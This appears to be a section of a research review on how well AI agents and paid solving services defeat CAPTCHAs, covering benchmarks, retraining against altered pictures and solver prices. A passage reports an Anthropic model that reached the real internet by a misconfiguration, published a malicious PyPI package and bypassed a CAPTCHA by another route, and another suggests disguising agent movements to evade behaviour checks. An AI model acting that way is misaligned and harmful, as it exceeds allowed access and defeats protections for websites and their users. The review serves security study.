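A CAPTCHA meets the first four conditions almost by design, although a website that limits attempts weakens the third. It doesn't meet the fifth because it returns only pass or fail, but Wei notes that averaging many such results gives a graded score. He also notes that preparation, such as supplying an answer key, can make a task easier to verify, and a CAPTCHA generator always has an answer key.

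Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. If so, there are too few of them for a comparison to show that verifiability made the difference, and he offers no controlled test. The law also applies only to solvable tasks, so a defender can say that any task AI still fails at is impossible.

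That exception does not apply to CAPTCHAs, because people pass them. The history of broken schemes fits the law, but the law doesn't predict when a particular puzzle will be broken. In Zhang and colleagues' test of adding up dice, people succeeded 83% of the time and the best system 22.5%, although a computer can check the answer instantly. The failure of training on rewards alone also shows that a perfect grader is of little use to a solver that almost never succeeds.

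### Progress that attackers do not pay for

The gap between human and machine pass rates closes because only the machine's rate can rise much. A person may get better at one type of puzzle with practice, but a website has to admit people who have never seen that type before.

Solvers improve even when nobody is working on CAPTCHAs. Wang's and Zhang's teams both started from Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops for general use and lets anyone download. Google's general model Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2% of the Zhang team's puzzles without any training by the team, almost as many as the model the team had trained. The attackers who beat reCAPTCHA's picture grids in 2016 also relied on general image-recognition services.

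General progress does not raise scores evenly. A larger Qwen model scored 11.4%, the same as the smaller one, and the general models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison ranged from 49.4% to 69.2%. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was more than a year old by then, so the range is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would score.

Developers of AI agents, which operate software on a user's behalf, also have a legitimate reason to work on solving CAPTCHAs, because one failed puzzle can stop an agent halfway through a long task. These developers publish training sets and trained models, and attackers can use both.

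### Why a CAPTCHA has no key length

Cryptographers also face attackers who get better, and they respond with longer keys. If an attacker can find a secret key only by trying every possibility, adding one bit doubles the number of possibilities, and adding 20 bits multiplies it by about a million. The honest user's computer does slightly more work and still decrypts the message correctly every time.

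Unlike a longer key, more distortion in a CAPTCHA makes people fail too. The closest equivalent to a longer key is repetition, which von Ahn and colleagues proposed. Suppose that people pass a puzzle 93% of the time and a program passes 40% of the time. If a visitor must pass three independent rounds, people get through 0.93³ ≈ 80% of the time and the program 0.40³ ≈ 6% of the time, so the gap grows from 53 percentage points to 74. If the program improves to 90% on a single puzzle, it gets through all three rounds 0.90³ ≈ 73% of the time. The gap then grows only from 3 points to between 7 and 8, and the website still turns away about a fifth of its human visitors.

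A more forgiving rule lets visitors make a few mistakes. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, 2007) opens with the example of CAPTCHAs and studies how far many challenges can widen a gap between users and attackers. If people solve 93% of puzzles and a program solves 40%, a website can set eight puzzles and allow two mistakes. More than 98% of people then pass, compared with about 5% of the program's attempts. If the program solves 90%, the website needs more than 900 puzzles to let through at least 95% of people and at most 5% of the program's attempts. If the rates are equal, no number of puzzles and no pass mark will separate people from programs.

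Adding rounds resembles adding bits to a key in that each round multiplies the attacker's chance of success by the same factor, but here that factor is the solver's pass rate. Each round removes 60% of the remaining chance for a solver that passes 40% of the time, but only 10% for one that passes 90% of the time, while people lose 7% of theirs. After ten rounds, the better solver would have a 35% chance of success and people would have 48%. An attacker who trains a better solver therefore makes every round less useful, including rounds the designer has not yet added.

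These calculations assume that the rounds are independent. That may be wrong for people, since someone with poor eyesight is likely to fail every time. It may also be wrong for programs if a website uses one kind of puzzle for all three rounds. The solver that Zhang and colleagues trained on worked solutions passed 70.5% of puzzles overall, but more than 99% of some kinds and less than 10% of others. It would pass three puzzles of randomly mixed kinds about 35% of the time (0.705³). If all three were of the same randomly chosen kind, it would pass about 52% of the time, because it would nearly always pass all three when the kind was one it solves reliably.

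### Altering the pictures

An operator might instead try to make puzzles harder only for programs. Small changes to a picture's pixels, calculated from how a particular image classifier works, can make that classifier misidentify an object that people can usually still recognise easily.

*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) tested this defence against a solver that learns. The solver combines two models. A fast detector identifies the object in a picture in about 4 milliseconds, but only if the object belongs to a category it knows. A vision-language model takes about 225 milliseconds but can also recognise other objects. The solver uses the detector when it is confident and the vision-language model otherwise. Together, the two models identified 85.4% of pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for the detector alone and 80.5% for the vision-language model alone.

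The slower model's answers also serve as labels for training the faster one, a detector, without using the website's verdict. After retraining on ten pictures of taxis, about as many as two puzzles contain, the detector recognised 96% of taxis on average. After training on five pictures of boats, it recognised only 48% of them, probably because a yacht and a rowing boat look so different. These figures are rough, since each trial tested the detector on only five pictures. With five training pictures, learning taxis made the detector about 7 percentage points worse at the old categories, and learning boats made it about 17 points worse.

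Salman and Bicakci then altered the pictures to fool the detector, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to zero. The vision-language model's accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 75.0%, because the changes had been calculated for the detector. The vision-language model could therefore label the altered pictures, and the detector could be retrained on them. With about 1,800 of these pictures, or 200 puzzles, the detector's accuracy on altered pictures recovered to 57%. With about 10,800 it reached 65%, although its accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped from 83% to 73%.

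The researchers also simulated a contest of 12 monthly rounds. Each month, the operator trains its own copy of the detector and uses it to calculate new alterations. The solver then retrains on the altered pictures. The four versions of the simulation differed in whether the detector's teacher made mistakes and in how exactly the operator could copy its training. In every version, average accuracy after retraining was between 60% and 64%.

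The versions differed more before retraining. A detector trained on perfect labels averaged only 28.4% when the operator could copy its training exactly. A detector trained on the vision-language model's labels averaged 58.2%, even though about 30% of those labels were wrong. The wrong labels made it learn differently from the operator's copy, so changes that fooled the copy worked less well on the detector. An attacker with a cheap, error-prone source of labels was therefore no easier to stop than one with perfect labels.

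The simulation covers only an operator who targets the detector and doesn't know that a vision-language model is involved. A real operator might alter pictures to fool both models, which would corrupt the labels that make recovery possible.

Salman and Bicakci also tried their solver on Google's public demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2. It passed all 100 sessions, typically in about 35 seconds, and solved 87.9% of the puzzles at the first attempt, so its true failure rate per session there is probably below about 3%. However, a demonstration page has no accounts or tickets to protect, and a busy website might respond differently to thousands of attempts. The trial used the same models as the main laboratory tests, so it doesn't show how well the solver learns.

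A solver that was right about 85.4% of pictures in the laboratory would complete a grid of nine only 24% of the time if its errors were independent, yet it managed 87.9% on the demonstration page. The laboratory task was harder because the solver had to name the main object from 16 categories, whereas in a real puzzle it only has to decide whether each picture contains, say, a bus. The 60–64% accuracy after retraining therefore cannot be converted into a pass rate on real puzzles.

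### Hiding the verdict and changing the test

Operators can also try to give solvers less to learn from. Kwon and Cha designed a CAPTCHA that makes its grading uncertain and includes trap images to detect bots. They wanted to prevent oracle attacks, in which an attacker discovers the right answers by interacting with the CAPTCHA (Hernández-Castro, Li and R-Moreno, 2020, *All about uncertainties and traps*). *An oracle-based attack on CAPTCHAs protected against oracle attacks*, an earlier account of the attack on this scheme, describes two design flaws that still let an attacker learn the correct grading.

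Even a scheme without such flaws would have to mislead attackers without wrongly rejecting honest visitors. If a website randomly reversed one verdict in five, an attacker would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts to detect the same difference between two answers. That would hinder a person but not a program that makes thousands of attempts. The website would also turn away a fifth of the people who answered correctly.

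A website could inconvenience visitors less by accepting every answer at first and deleting the bots' accounts a week later. The attacker would learn more slowly, and might not know whether the puzzle or something else had exposed the bots. But the bots could send spam for that week, and the attacker could still see which accounts survived.

Neither measure affects a solver that gets its labels from a source other than the CAPTCHA's verdicts. Wang's and Zhang's teams generated their own puzzles and answers, and Salman and Bicakci used a second model as the teacher.

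Changing the test regularly is more promising, because trained solvers lose much of their skill when the puzzles change. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of their solver on 151 puzzles from another collection, which were of familiar kinds but looked different. The pass rate fell from 68.1% to 29.8% for the version trained only on worked solutions, and from 82.9% to 66.2% for the version also trained with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues' best solver passed 71.7% of their own test puzzles but only 20.0% of an outside collection that includes puzzles derived from real websites. They also report that training on an earlier dataset, ReCAP, made models worse at some kinds of puzzle it did not include.

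To benefit from this, an operator has to change the test faster than attackers can retrain, and retraining can be quick. The reinforcement learning for CaptchaMind took 20 hours. Salman and Bicakci's detector recovered most of its lost accuracy after about 200 puzzles. At the speed of their live trial, one machine could collect that many in about an hour if the website did not block it. If retraining took another day, an operator that changed its puzzles monthly would hold the solver back for only a day or two each month.

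An operator can automate the alterations to its pictures and issue new alterations every hour, but Salman and Bicakci did not simulate this. New kinds of puzzle take longer because somebody has to invent each one, write a generator for it, and check that people can pass. They also do less to stop a general model, which may solve an unfamiliar puzzle without retraining.

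## Which tests do AI agents still fail, and how long do such gaps last?

General AI models can attempt puzzles they weren't trained on, so researchers give them many kinds to find out which ones still separate people from machines. In 2025 agents failed most of these puzzles. By 2026 the best agents could solve several that no agent had solved a year earlier, but they still did badly on puzzles that required an exact position, a count of small objects, or a series of steps without a mistake.

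### Twenty puzzles in a browser

For *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, in the style of commercial services such as reCAPTCHA. They left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because ordinary programs already solve both. They then connected each of nine models to software that shows it screenshots of a web page and lets it click, drag and type.

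People solved 93.3% of the CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's o3 did best among the models, with 40.0%, about 53 percentage points below people. GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 20.0%.

Each agent tried only one puzzle of each of the 20 kinds, so o3's 40% means it solved about eight, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Luo and colleagues do not state how many people they tested. Their breakdown by kind also doesn't always match the overall scores. In the breakdown, o1, an older OpenAI model, solves five kinds, but its overall score of 5% amounts to one puzzle. Even so, the gap between people and o3 is too large to be due to chance, because people would still be more than 30 points ahead if o3's true rate were 61%.

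Nine of the 20 kinds defeated every agent:

- adding up the numbers on dice
- sliding a piece into place
- clicking icons in a given order
- placing a dot at the end of a car's path
- clicking the largest region in a drawing
- clicking a particular element of a geometric figure
- finding the picture in which a character sits in a given seat
- matching a pattern of connections
- clicking to continue while avoiding a decoy

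### The same puzzles without a browser

*COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from CaptchaMind's, tested newer models on 378 puzzles covering 18 of these kinds. Instead of using a browser, each model received the picture and the instruction and replied in text with a number, a grid cell or a pair of coordinates. GPT-5 did best, solving 59.4% with the original instructions and 60.7% when the researchers rewrote them to spell out the task.

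Much of the rise from 40% to about 60% may come from removing the browser rather than from better agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 25.0% in the test with a browser and 50.2% in the test without one. The browser score was five out of 20, which fits a true rate of at most about 47%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. An agent in a browser has to find the puzzle, move the pointer and press the submit button, and it can fail at any of these even when it has worked out the answer.

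Nine kinds of CAPTCHA had defeated every agent in the browser. In the offline set, the models' average success rate was above 40% on each of three kinds (the seats, the connections and the decoy), around 30% on the geometric figures, and below 20% on each of four others (dice, ordered icons, the dot at the end of the path, and the largest region). The offline set did not include the ninth kind, the sliding piece.

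Two more kinds averaged below 20%. One asks the visitor to rotate an object until it faces a given direction, and the other asks them to select every square of a finely divided picture that contains a given object. The o3 model had solved both in the browser test, but that test had only one example of each kind, too few to show that it could solve them reliably.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues call a kind of puzzle broken if models solve it more than 40% of the time on average, because a solver with a 40% pass rate gets through within three attempts 78% of the time. That is lenient by older standards. Bursztein and colleagues counted a scheme as broken at 1% in 2011, and Microsoft had aimed for 0.01%. GPT-5 solved 10% of the ordered-icon puzzles, 15% of the dot puzzles, 20% of the largest-region puzzles and 30% of the finely divided pictures. By either older standard, it had already broken all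 four of these "hard" kinds.

GPT-5 scored zero on the remaining puzzles, dice and rotation. Its rotation score rose to 50% when the researchers put two worked examples before the puzzle. They also ran five sessions of three attempts each, in which the model kept its earlier reasoning and was told only whether each answer had passed. It solved at least one rotation puzzle in two of the five sessions, and at least one dice puzzle in one. Five sessions are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a model can score zero on the first attempt and still be able to do the task.

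### Checking how the agent moves

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, returned to the browser with newer models. The name stands for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification". The benchmark has ten families of puzzle, including typing distorted text, aligning a slider, fitting a jigsaw piece, clicking icons in order, putting swapped picture tiles back, and moving pieces on a small board to make five in a row. The researchers tested eight models in four settings:

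- **Clean page:** the puzzle appears alone, and only the final answer counts.
- **Cluttered page:** the puzzle appears among other web content, which can include decoy buttons.
- **Harder variants:** five families become more demanding, for instance with a smaller slider handle and less room for error.
- **Movement check:** in eight families, the answer counts only if the record of clicks and drags also passes a set of rules.

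The table gives average success rates for the five strongest models. The fourth and fifth columns cover the same eight families, so the difference between them is the effect of the movement check.

| Model | Clean page, ten families | Cluttered page, ten families | Harder variants, five families | Answer only, eight families | Answer and movements, eight families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
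| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 97.8% on the ordinary versions of those five families, so its score fell by about 36 percentage points on the harder variants, not the 28 implied by the table.

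These figures don't measure the gap between people and machines, because Song and colleagues report no human pass rate. If people did as well here as in Open CaptchaWorld, they would be only about three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the clean pages, but people may find these puzzles easier or harder. The missing figure matters most for the harder variants, because a smaller slider handle and a tighter tolerance make the task harder for people too, especially on a phone or if their hands shake.

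The movement check produced the largest fall, from 88.0% to 23.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its rules vary by puzzle family. For sliders and jigsaw pieces, the record must show a continuous drag. For clicks on a series of targets, the rules reject an agent that clicks at almost the same distance and direction from the centre of every target, since people are less regular. Other rules reject an agent that repeats a wrong choice or changes a board in a way no single legal move could.

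Several of these rules catch an agent for moving like a machine, even if it has solved the puzzle. A short script could split one jump of the slider into many small movements, or shift each click by a few random pixels. Song and colleagues did not test this, but there is some reason to expect it to work. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents learned human-like patterns of interaction and got past CAPTCHAs that judge behaviour. However, a real website can collect much more information than this benchmark does, including the visitor's device and network address. The score of 23.8% is therefore best read as the success rate of an agent that does not try to disguise its movements.

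The individual scores are also noisy. GPT-5.4 restored swapped tiles 36.5% of the time without the check and 50.25% with it, even though adding a check can only turn passes into failures on the same puzzles. Its slider score rose from 68.5% on a clean page to 100% on a cluttered one. Song and colleagues collected the results in separate batches and do not report how many puzzles each score covers. A difference of 10 or 15 points on one family of puzzles may be noise, but a fall of 64 points across eight families is too large to dismiss.

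### Where agents go wrong

The three sets of experiments used different models and puzzles, but they found similar mistakes.

Agents often identify the right target but click in the wrong place. In one dot puzzle, GPT-5 correctly described following a green path from the car to the path's far end, but gave a point more than 700 pixels from the target. When it had to click icons in order, it usually named the right sequence, but its clicks landed 40 to 300 pixels from the icons. When it had to find the largest region of a drawing, it chose one that looked broad without carefully comparing the areas.

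Agents fail at counting for a related reason. In one dice puzzle, GPT-5 answered 92 when the correct total was 69. Its addition was correct, so the error was in how it read the image. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that it read the sides of some dice as well as the tops, or counted some dice twice. In all four failures they examined, the total was too high, by between 9 and 26.

These explanations rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which may not fully describe how it reached its answer. Anthropic gives the same caution about its own models, calling such reasoning a useful but imperfect tool. The wrong coordinates and totals appear in the output itself, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on that reasoning.

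Long puzzles also require an agent to keep track of what it has done. Song and colleagues saw agents forget which targets they had already selected, submit too early, or carry on after the page had changed. After failing, some agents resubmitted the same answer or clicked the same coordinates again. On cluttered pages, some clicked where the puzzle would have been on a clean page.

Small error rates compound over several steps, as they did over Asirra's 12 pictures. An agent that gets each click right 86% of the time completes a puzzle with four ordered icons only 55% of the time (0.86⁴), which is about what Claude Opus 4.6 scored on ordered icons. Raising its accuracy per click by 11 points, to 97%, would raise its pass rate by 34 points, to 89%. A puzzle with many steps can look secure until shortly before agents can solve it, so a low pass rate is a poor guide to how long agents will keep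 failing.

### Solvers that break the task into parts

So far the models have worked largely unaided. An attacker can surround a model with other software, and the results then look different.

In 2025, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan, a solver that uses a vision-language model to plan its actions in the browser. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles in a controlled setting and 70.6% of 3,000 on live websites, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. (GPT-5 also scored 60.7%, but on different puzzles.) Halligan did worse on puzzles with continuous movements or three-dimensional scenes than on those with a fixed set of choices. Oedipus, another solver from 2025, splits each puzzle into smaller steps before passing them to a language model. It solved 63.5% of a set of puzzles that require reasoning.

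Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested only models without such help, but argue that the limits they found apply to agents too. They reason that a tool for moving the mouse precisely won't help a model that can't tell where the target is. That is true, but the argument applies less to tools that help the model see, such as the detector in Salman and Bicakci's solver or software that enlarges part of the picture.

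One kind of puzzle shows a three-dimensional scene and asks the user to identify the object that stands in a given relation to another. Seven general models made 210 attempts at 30 such puzzles and succeeded 17 times, and the best model solved 16.7%. By the 40% standard, the puzzle is secure. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues also report that in 2021 Gao and colleagues achieved high success rates on visual reasoning puzzles, using separate components designed for each type of puzzle. A website that relied on general models failing in 2025 might have chosen a kind of puzzle that specialised solvers had beaten four years earlier.

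### A model stuck at a sign-up form

In September 2026 Anthropic published a transcript that shows an agent dealing with real CAPTCHAs. Anthropic had been testing the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise against a fictional company. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. The model set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an account to do this, and the sign-up form had a CAPTCHA.

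The press treated this as a story about a simple test stumping a bot, as in Capelouto (2026), *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, and the model did struggle. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) describes a puzzle in which the model had to pick the shape that did not match the others. It kept going over the same pictures without settling on an answer, and the puzzle expired. At another point it did not recognise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* adds that the model failed a puzzle with five letters, then one with crocodiles, and was then given one with frogs.

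An agent can also fail by being too slow. When a visitor passes this kind of CAPTCHA, the service issues a token, and the visitor must submit the form before the token expires. Inc. Russia reports that the website rejected the model's form because the model was too slow, even though it appeared to have solved the puzzle. The model got in once it went through the steps faster. It then published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

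The model never solved a different CAPTCHA, a slider puzzle it met while looking for a phone number to verify an e-mail address. It instead found an e-mail provider that did not ask for a phone number, and carried on. A CAPTCHA offers little protection if an agent can reach the same goal by a route without one.

It is unclear how much of the model's effort went into CAPTCHAs. Inc. Russia counts about 150 of the transcript's 1,022 pages, while *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026) reports hundreds. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who drew attention to the episode, put the share at about 95%, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's timeline. The model took 1,881 actions and published the package after about 1,400 of them. About 475 of the 1,881 came while it was searching for an e-mail provider or a phone number, though some of those searches also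 led to CAPTCHAs.

Although the transcript records only one run by one model and so can't give a pass rate, it shows a kind of failure that benchmarks can miss. Song and colleagues allowed each agent 20 minutes per puzzle, but a live website may allow far less. In the offline tests, GPT-5 took an average of 43 seconds on the six hardest kinds of puzzle when it had worked examples to read, and more than 90 seconds on the dice. In tests by Searles and colleagues, people took 15 to 26 seconds on picture grids. A website could exploit this difference with a short time limit, but the limit would also turn away slower people, and a faster model would remove the advantage.

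Some reports suggest that newer models do better. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, mentions unofficial claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", Neal Agarwal's browser game of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. He concludes that "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Even if the claims are accurate, finishing the game would show persistence and a broad range of skills, but it would not show how often the model passes the CAPTCHAs that websites use. The game was not designed to protect anything, and some levels leave players to work out the rules. One of Schneier's readers reported being unable to get past level 4.

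### Puzzles designed around the weaknesses

Some researchers have used these failures to design new CAPTCHAs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend that websites ask for an exact position instead of a choice from a grid, add some counting, and combine several such demands in one puzzle. As an example, they modify a puzzle that GPT-5 solved more than 95% of the time, in which visitors select the squares that contain a given animal. In the new version, visitors click on every visible eye of the animal, to within 15 pixels. Some animals appear in profile, so a solver can't assume that there are two eyes.

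GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. Some of their clicks landed on the face but too far from the eye, and some landed on a cheek, apparently because the models predicted a second eye there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 23.3% and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 20.0%. The 23.3% rate is the one that matters to a website, because an attacker can choose whichever model works best.

The models that scored zero may still be able to solve some of these puzzles. The other two scores correspond to seven and six successes out of 30, which suggests that each model attempted about 30 puzzles. A model that fails 30 times in a row may still have a true pass rate of up to about 10%.

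Wang, Zhu and colleagues didn't test people on the new puzzle, but they argue that people find it natural to point at eyes and that clear pictures are less tiring than distorted ones. Both claims are plausible, but a target 15 pixels in radius is small for a finger on a phone, and people may disagree about whether a half-hidden eye is visible. Without a measured human pass rate, the eye puzzle doesn't yet meet the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA.

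The study did not include a solver trained on the new puzzle either. An attacker could mark the eyes in a few hundred animal photographs and train a small detector to find them. The detector would not need a concept of an animal or any reasoning about how many eyes should be visible. But locating an eye exactly is harder than recognising a taxi, so this detector would probably need more examples than Salman and Bicakci's did. Wang, Zhu and colleagues accept that a fixed design eventually becomes vulnerable to training, and advise operators to vary the pictures and instructions regularly.

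A 2026 preprint by Liu, Luo and colleagues, several of whom had also built Open CaptchaWorld, proposes "next-gen CAPTCHAs". Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested seven general models on two of its designs. In one, the visitor must pick out shapes with a given number of holes, and the models failed all 140 attempts. In the other, the visitor must count particular symbols in a partly covered grid. The models succeeded in 6 of 210 attempts, and the best model had a 10% success rate. These results are stronger evidence than a designer's own test because the researchers did not design the puzzles. But the models had no special training here either, and an attacker could easily generate such grids to train on.

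IllusionCAPTCHA, by Ding and colleagues (2025), builds its puzzles from visual illusions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that leading models did little better on it than random guessing. The protection this gives depends on the number of answer choices. If a puzzle offers four, a bot that guesses at random gets through a quarter of the time, so the website needs several rounds to keep it out.

Results from training on similar puzzles suggest caution about all of these designs. CaptchaMind's training puzzles included ordered icons, dice and sliders, which had defeated every agent in May 2025, and the trained solver passed most of its test puzzles. A model's failure on a puzzle it has never practised is good evidence that the puzzle will stop attackers who use a downloaded model unchanged, but much weaker evidence that it will stop attackers who train a model on similar puzzles.

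### How long the gaps have lasted

The best way to measure how long a gap lasts would be to give the same puzzles to people and to each new model under the same conditions. None of these studies does that, so the table below compares similar kinds of puzzle from three of them.

| Kind of puzzle | Luo and colleagues: nine agents in a browser, 2025 | Wang, Zhu and colleagues: models without a browser, 2025 | Song and colleagues: Claude Opus 4.6 in a browser, 2026 |
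|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the pictures that show a given object | six agents solved it | above 60% on average | 98% |
| Slide a piece into place | no agent solved it | not tested | 98% |
| Click icons in order | no agent solved it | 10% (GPT-5) | 56% |
| Place a dot at the end of a path | no agent solved it | 15% (GPT-5) | not tested |
| Add up dice | no agent solved it | 0% (GPT-5) | not tested |

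Agents improved fastest on the sliding-piece puzzle. In May 2025 all nine agents failed it, and about a year later one agent solved 98% of puzzles of this kind. Part of the change may come from differences between the two sets of puzzles, such as how exactly the piece had to fit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75% on the harder versions of the jigsaw. Even so, a somewhat easier puzzle is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

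Agents improved more slowly on ordered-icon puzzles, and the best agent in the comparison still passes only 56% of them. But a puzzle that a bot passes half the time is already too weak to prevent bulk sign-ups.

These dates come from laboratory tests of general models. A motivated attacker could have broken the same puzzles earlier by training a solver or splitting the task into parts. But live websites have other defences that benchmarks lack. Once researchers publish a set of puzzles, developers can also train on it, so later scores may reflect practice on those puzzles as well as general progress.

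The puzzle that asks users to add up dice has resisted AI agents the longest. No agent could solve it in May 2025, and in the 2026 CaptchaArena tests the best system still scored about 60 points below people. But people also found it harder than the average puzzle, and a website that chose it because machines do so badly on it would turn away about one human visitor in six.

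## What is a CAPTCHA worth once machines can pass it?

An attacker doesn't need a program that can solve CAPTCHAs if he can pay people to solve them. Once answers have a market price, a CAPTCHA no longer shows whether a visit comes from an automated client, but it still adds a cost to each attempt. Its value then depends on how much an attacker pays per success and how much that success earns him. By 2010, when programs still did badly on the leading schemes, cheap labour had pushed the price of an answer down to about a tenth of a cent.

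### Buying answers by the thousand

Solving services sell CAPTCHA answers in bulk. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this trade from both sides in *Re: CAPTCHAs*. As customers, they sent a puzzle every five minutes to eight services between September 2009 and February 2010, using schemes from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. As workers, they joined two of the job sites that supply the labour and recorded more than 53,000 puzzles in 82 days. They didn't want to solve puzzles for attackers, so they passed each one back to the same service and paid for the answer. They also interviewed the owner of one service, whom they call Mr. E.

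The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand answers. Half of the answers arrived within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20. At seven of the eight services, 86% to 89% of answers were right, and at the eighth about 80% were. The researchers had no answer key, so they treated the services' most common answer to each puzzle as correct. When they checked about 1,000 puzzles by hand, that answer was wrong for about 8%.

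The workers also adapted to new schemes. Motoyama and colleagues made their own version of Asirra, the test with photographs of cats and dogs, and sent it to the services without warning. At the most expensive service, workers solved an average of 39.9% of the tests over 12 days, and their error rate fell during that time. Another service, DeCaptcher, began selling Asirra answers about five weeks after Microsoft put the test on one of its websites. A redesign therefore protects a website only briefly from paid workers, much as it does from a program that learns.

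Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is best understood as an economic obstacle. Anyone could buy a million answers for as little as $1,000, so CAPTCHAs did not keep automated clients out. But paying for answers reduced every attacker's profit and stopped attacks that would have earned less than the answers cost.

### Labour set the ceiling

In 2007 employers commonly paid workers as much as $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. A typical offer was $1.50 by the middle of 2008 and $1 a year later. By 2010 it was 75 cents, and some workers earned 50 cents. Anyone with an internet connection could do the work, so employers shifted their hiring from eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. A worker who takes 12 seconds per puzzle solves 300 an hour, which at 75 cents per thousand comes to about 22 cents an hour.

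Because of these wages, an attacker never has to pay more than the price of a human answer, however hard a CAPTCHA is for programs. A designer can raise that price only by making the puzzle take people longer. Asirra, for example, took DeCaptcher's workers a median of 39 seconds to solve, compared with 17 for ordinary text, and the service charged $4 per thousand instead of $2. But a puzzle that takes workers longer will usually take honest visitors longer too.

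Software had to compete with these wages, and in 2010 it mostly failed. Motoyama and colleagues imagined a service that pays $10,000 for a program that solves a new scheme 30% of the time. If human solvers charged 50 cents per thousand answers, the program would have to succeed 20 million times to recover its cost, which would take about 65 million attempts. The researchers estimated that the whole industry could produce about a million answers a day, so 20 million was nearly three weeks of its output. Websites could often change their puzzles before a single service reached that number. In December 2009 news spread of a program that could solve the current version of reCAPTCHA with 18% accuracy, and by late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles. Mr. E had tried such software and called it "a big waste of time". Xrumer, a $540 program for spamming discussion forums, also added a connection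 to human solving services in 2009.

The calculation depends on the $10,000 cost of skilled programming, which had to start again after each redesign. An attacker who uses machine learning spends much less. If retraining an existing model on a new scheme costs $200 in computer time, the attacker recovers that cost after 400,000 successes at the same wage. The industry of 2010 did that much work in less than half a day.

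### Prices since 2010

The trade has changed along with CAPTCHAs. In 2010 a customer sent a picture and received text. Today an outside provider such as Google usually runs the test, and the customer needs the token that the provider issues to visitors who pass. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes how solving services obtain this token. The customer's program copies the page's address and the public key that identifies the website to the provider, and sends both to the service. A worker's browser then contacts the provider as though it were on that page, without ever visiting the website. Once the worker passes the test, the service sends the token to the customer's program, which submits it with the form.

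The worker's software has to receive the page's address, so Nguyen and colleagues could pose as workers and see which websites customers were attacking. In 92 days they recorded 425,257 attacks on 1,417 sites. About 60% were on Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Others were attempts to get tickets for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil, appointments at a Spanish visa site in China, payouts from lawsuits, and data from US state governments. The services they found charged about $1 to $4 per thousand answers, so the answers for all these attacks would have cost roughly $425 to $1,700.

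*How Secure is Your Website?* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested five CAPTCHA-solving services on each type of CAPTCHA every five minutes for a day. Four of the services advertised human workers and charged between $0.95 and $2.99 per thousand for reCAPTCHA v2. The fifth, CapSolver, advertised only software and charged $0.80. Its speed was consistent with that claim, and it passed more than 80% of the time on most types. For hCaptcha it charged $0.60 per thousand, about a third of the lowest price for human workers. But the services could not always solve the CAPTCHAs they listed. CapSolver and two others listed a price for FunCaptcha, a puzzle from Arkose Labs, but failed every time they tried it on Microsoft's sign-up page.

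Software had become about as accurate as people a little earlier. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compares a program with five services that use people to solve CAPTCHAs, each of which received 500 puzzles. The program was more accurate than two services and slightly less accurate than the other three, and it was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest.

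In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues report the most recent list prices, which ran from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand. They built their own websites, bought tokens from seven services, and had each CAPTCHA provider check whether the tokens were valid. They ran 100 trials for each service on each type of CAPTCHA it supported. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives a range of $1 to $4 for human services, but takes it from earlier publications, so it isn't independent evidence that prices have held steady.

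| Published | Researchers | What they priced | Price per 1,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Motoyama and colleagues | distorted text, human workers | $1–$20 | 86–89% at seven of eight services |
| 2023 | Jin and colleagues | reCAPTCHA v2, advertised as human | $0.95–$2.99 | about 90% in most cases |
| 2023 | Jin and colleagues | reCAPTCHA v2, advertised as software | $0.80 | over 80% |
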